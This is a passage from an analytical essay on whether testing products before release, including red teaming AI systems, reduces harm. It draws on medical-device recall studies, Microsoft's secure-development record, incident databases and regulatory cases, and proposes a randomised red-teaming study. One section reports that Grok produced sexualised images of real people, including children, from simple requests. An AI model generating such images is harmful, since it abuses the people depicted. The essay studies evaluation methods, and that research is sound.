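These averages appear to cover only the 60 recalled devices, because 182 events divided by 60 is 3.0, which matches the overall average in the letter. Across all 950 devices, the average would be about 0.2. The table suggests that, among recalled devices, those without validation tended to have more recalls, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely a new device is to be recalled.

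Tinglong Dai, the study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that he considers the lack of required clinical studies one of the most important drivers of recalls. The data are consistent with this, but they show only a correlation between missing validation and recalls.

### The later study and its wide intervals

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. It also uses problem reports from the FDA and from regulators in 18 European countries. Its model uses a device's characteristics and reported problems to estimate how soon the device will be recalled. The last column below gives the estimates for a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems.

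| Clinical study reported | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. In the model, their estimated risk is only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of recall at any given time, was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. The researchers still report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

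The model may also understate the benefit of clinical studies because it adjusts for problems reported after the device went on sale. If a company recalls a device because doctors have trouble using it, and a clinical study would have prevented that trouble, adjusting for those problems removes part of the study's benefit from the estimate. The statistical method also pulls weak estimates towards no effect, to avoid false alarms. The real difference could lie between the model's estimate of a third and the threefold gap in the raw counts, or outside that range.

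The two medical studies aren't independent of each other, since both started from the FDA's list and cover many of the same devices. The number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the best predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data. A reported study may also be a poor one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 had details of the study's design.

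### What else could explain the recalls

Company size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies. Public companies probably sell more of each device, so faults are more likely to be noticed. The researchers suggest that investors may also press them to launch faster. The adjustment for company type only partly controls for size, because some public companies are much larger than others.

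Device type matters at least as much. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. The hazard ratio for the combined devices was 4.45, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66, which is much firmer evidence than the model gives for clinical studies. Hardware can overheat or break, which testing the AI would not prevent.

Neither study measured how often doctors used each device. A rare error will show up sooner in a scanner that reads a thousand images a day than in one that reads ten.

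Companies also differ in how willing they are to recall a product. A careful manufacturer may run a trial and watch closely for problems afterwards, so it could recall more devices than a careless rival with worse products. This would make testing look less useful than it is. A company can also fix a fault with a software update, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the company labelled it a recall.

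These studies support clinical testing of a device with one defined task, such as finding tumours in scans, where doctors can check its answers. The closest equivalent for a wellbeing chatbot would be a trial with bereaved people before launch. Red teaming is less similar because it involves trying to trick the system, which few people do with a tumour detector. Users also find new tasks for a chatbot, and its developer may replace the model every few months.

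In the device studies, the problems people reported most often with recalled devices concerned how they used them, including uses the manufacturer had not expected. This result probably does carry over to chatbots, so companies that build them should expect this kind of failure. A test that only follows the intended instructions will miss it.

### Vulnerability counts before and after secure development

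Software companies have a longer record of assessing products before release. In the early 2000s Microsoft introduced its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which requires threat modelling, code review, security testing and a final review by a central team. Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of the SDL.

eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports that Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000, which it developed without the process, and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61%. Microsoft gave a similar figure, 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. A later comparison found 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista's first year and 129 in Windows XP's, according to Computerworld.

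Microsoft produced all of these counts, and it had a process and an operating system to promote. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) calls conclusive claims "premature" because the samples were small and the periods short, but it concludes a few pages later that the process is effective.

A count of vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. Businesses were slow to adopt Vista, so attackers and researchers may have had less reason to study it. Two outside analysts told Computerworld that Vista was more secure than XP, but both questioned the value of counting bugs. One of them, John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner, considered it more important to know which flaws attackers were targeting and how much trouble the patches caused.

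Outside researchers offered some support. In 2006 Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* relayed a comparison of Microsoft's and Oracle's databases by David Litchfield of NGS Software. He credited the SDL for the low number of flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server since 2002. He thought Oracle, whose database had fared worse, had no such process, though he was judging from the outside. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites tests by the researcher Dan Kaminsky that found significantly fewer vulnerabilities. He used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed data to see whether it breaks. This is a better method than counting bulletins, which depend on what other people happen to report, because a researcher can put the same effort into testing every version.

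An independent study of 2,422 open-source packages, which are pieces of code that other programmers reuse, found contrary evidence (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*). An automated tool scored each package's security practices from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the score explained only about 4% of the variation.

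Good practices probably don't cause vulnerabilities. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads, and popular packages attract both careful maintainers and people looking for flaws. The researchers could not adjust for popularity. They also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, which left out any package that good practices had kept free of reported flaws. The same misleading pattern could easily appear among AI products, since the companies that test most also tend to have the most users and the most outsiders attacking their products.

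Android provides clearer evidence, but for a different kind of measure. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Android's memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 within a few years. Google had been writing more of Android's new code in Rust, a programming language that prevents most such errors. Google (2025) estimates that its Rust code has about a thousandth as many of these flaws as its C and C++ code, after adjusting for the amount of code, which the Windows counts don't do. However, Google achieved this reduction by changing how it built the software, and testing the old code more thoroughly might have achieved much less.

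Microsoft's security team concluded from experience that threat modelling was the most valuable part of its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), because it stops engineers from introducing some flaws. The team did not see penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the finished product, as the way to achieve security. If such a test found many flaws, the team concluded that the earlier work had failed. This is opinion, as the company's paper admits, but it suggests that a study of AI assessment should measure design work separately from red teaming.

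### Why incident databases cannot settle the matter

Several public databases, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, collect reports of harm from AI. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call them good first steps but find that they lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The databases rely on volunteers to submit cases, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. Some definitions include near misses, which can greatly increase the count.

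Gaps in incident data can be badly misleading. Suppose one company has 100 million users and 100 incidents, and a database records half of them. Another has 10 million users and 20 incidents, and the database records a tenth of them. The database would then show 50 incidents for the first company and 2 for the second, even though the second had twice as many incidents per user.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
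|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million users | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 2 |
| Database incidents per million users | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose one company is twice as safe as a smaller one, but an incident database lists 25 times as many incidents for it, and more than twice as many per user. To compare their safety, a researcher would also need to know what share of incidents go unreported at each company, which the databases can't measure. The databases also seldom record what testing a product had before launch, so a researcher couldn't sort the incidents by amount of assessment even if the counts were complete.

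Mandatory reporting could improve incident counts. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim warn that using reports to punish companies makes it harder to learn from incidents, because companies that fear fines report less. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary and confidential system for reporting safety problems. A similar system for AI would probably collect more reports of near misses, but voluntary reports still wouldn't show how often near misses happen.

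### One product with a documented assessment and one under investigation

Individual cases can show how assessment might prevent harm. During the final security review of Windows Server 2003, for example, Microsoft significantly changed the product's default settings. In the two years after release, the company issued only one security bulletin for the product's web server. The flaw was in a component that customers had to install themselves, so it did not affect anyone who had left it out. Shipping fewer components by default is the kind of change that assessors ask for, and here it limited the damage from a flaw they had missed. But nobody knows how many bulletins the web server would have needed without the review.

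Regulators are asking whether Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, was adequately assessed at all. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could get Grok to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images with a simple typed request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

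EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cited press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

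The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions before deploying them, and whether it sent the Commission a report. In the UK, Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting X, and is examining whether the company updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. According to Ofcom's page on the case, it has since set aside whether X properly assessed risks to children, to concentrate on illegal content. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its duties. The EU case was still open in early December.

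A test would almost certainly have found this fault. A tester could have uploaded a photo of a consenting adult and typed the same request that users later did. It is less certain that X would have acted on the result. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, the company's priorities may have caused both the lack of assessment and the harm, and an assessment alone would have changed little. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. X knew about the problem by the time Ofcom contacted it, so ignorance can't explain why the problem continued after that.

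X or Grok's developers may have tested the image tools without mentioning it in the EU reports. The regulators can demand internal documents that would show whether such testing took place, which is one reason their decisions will be useful as evidence as well as law.

Another case shows a company identifying a risk and still failing to control it. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission found that the risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and remained largely unchanged. It considers both the assessments and the safeguards inadequate. The finding is preliminary and Meta can contest it, but it is a good reason to track whether companies fix the risks they identify, as well as how many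 assessments they complete.

None of these cases can show how much assessment helps on average. People investigated Grok because it caused a scandal. If ten other companies skipped assessment and had no incidents, nobody would have written about them, so a collection of scandals may make skipping assessment look more dangerous than it is.

### A study that companies could run

Outside researchers could begin with the risk reports that EU law requires platforms to publish. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public, searchable library of these reports and their independent audits. Researchers could record which new features each platform assessed before launch, then compare later incidents for assessed and unassessed features of the same platform. This would remove differences between companies but not between features,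 because platforms presumably take more care over the ones they expect to cause trouble.

A company could avoid that problem by choosing at random which products get a full red-team exercise. At Microsoft, for example, most products already launch without one because the red team can attack only a small share of what the company ships. The riskiest products should always get the exercise. The random choice would apply to the next group, where more products qualify than the team can take on. Every product would still get the normal review, but those selected would also get the exercise, time for repairs and a retest. Because selection is random, the selected and unselected products should have similar engineers, users and levels of risk on average.

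The researchers would have to set the same testing hours, instructions and repair time for every product that gets the extra assessment. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for red teams vary along thirteen dimensions, including their length and the limits they place on testers' activities. If one product gets two hours of vague testing and another gets two weeks with detailed instructions, averaging their results would reveal little about the effect of either assessment.

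After launch, reviewers would score a random sample of real conversations or agent tasks from consenting users, without knowing which products won the lottery. They would report harmful outcomes per 100,000 conversations or tasks, so the result wouldn't depend on who complains. Confirmed incidents per million uses could serve as a second measure.

Whether the study is feasible depends largely on what it measures. Suppose the researchers only recorded whether each product had a serious incident in its first year, and red teaming cut the share that did from 10% to 5%. They would need about 435 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At its 2025 pace of just over 100 operations a year, Microsoft's red team would need more than four years to test the products in the red-teamed group, even if it did nothing else.

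Comparing rates of harm takes far fewer products. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is how much the products' rates vary on a logarithmic scale and *δ* is the size of the effect on the same scale. If red teaming halves the rate, *δ* is ln 2, or 0.69. If *σ* is 1, which means that a product's rate typically differs from the middle of its group by a factor of up to about 2.7, then *n* is 33. A large company could find 66 suitable products within a year. It would need more if the products varied more or if red teaming had a smaller effect.

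The researchers should keep every product in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if the red team ran out of time. They should also report cancelled launches separately, because a product that never launches causes no incidents, and leaving it out could hide the assessment's most important effect. The company should register the plan in advance and let independent researchers analyse the data, so that it cannot publish only a flattering result.

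This study would measure the effect on fairly common harms, such as bad advice to distressed users or agents deleting the wrong files. It could not measure the effect on catastrophes, which are too rare to appear among 66 products and too serious to leave to a lottery. For those, companies would still have to rely on measuring how much effort skilled attackers need to defeat the safeguards.
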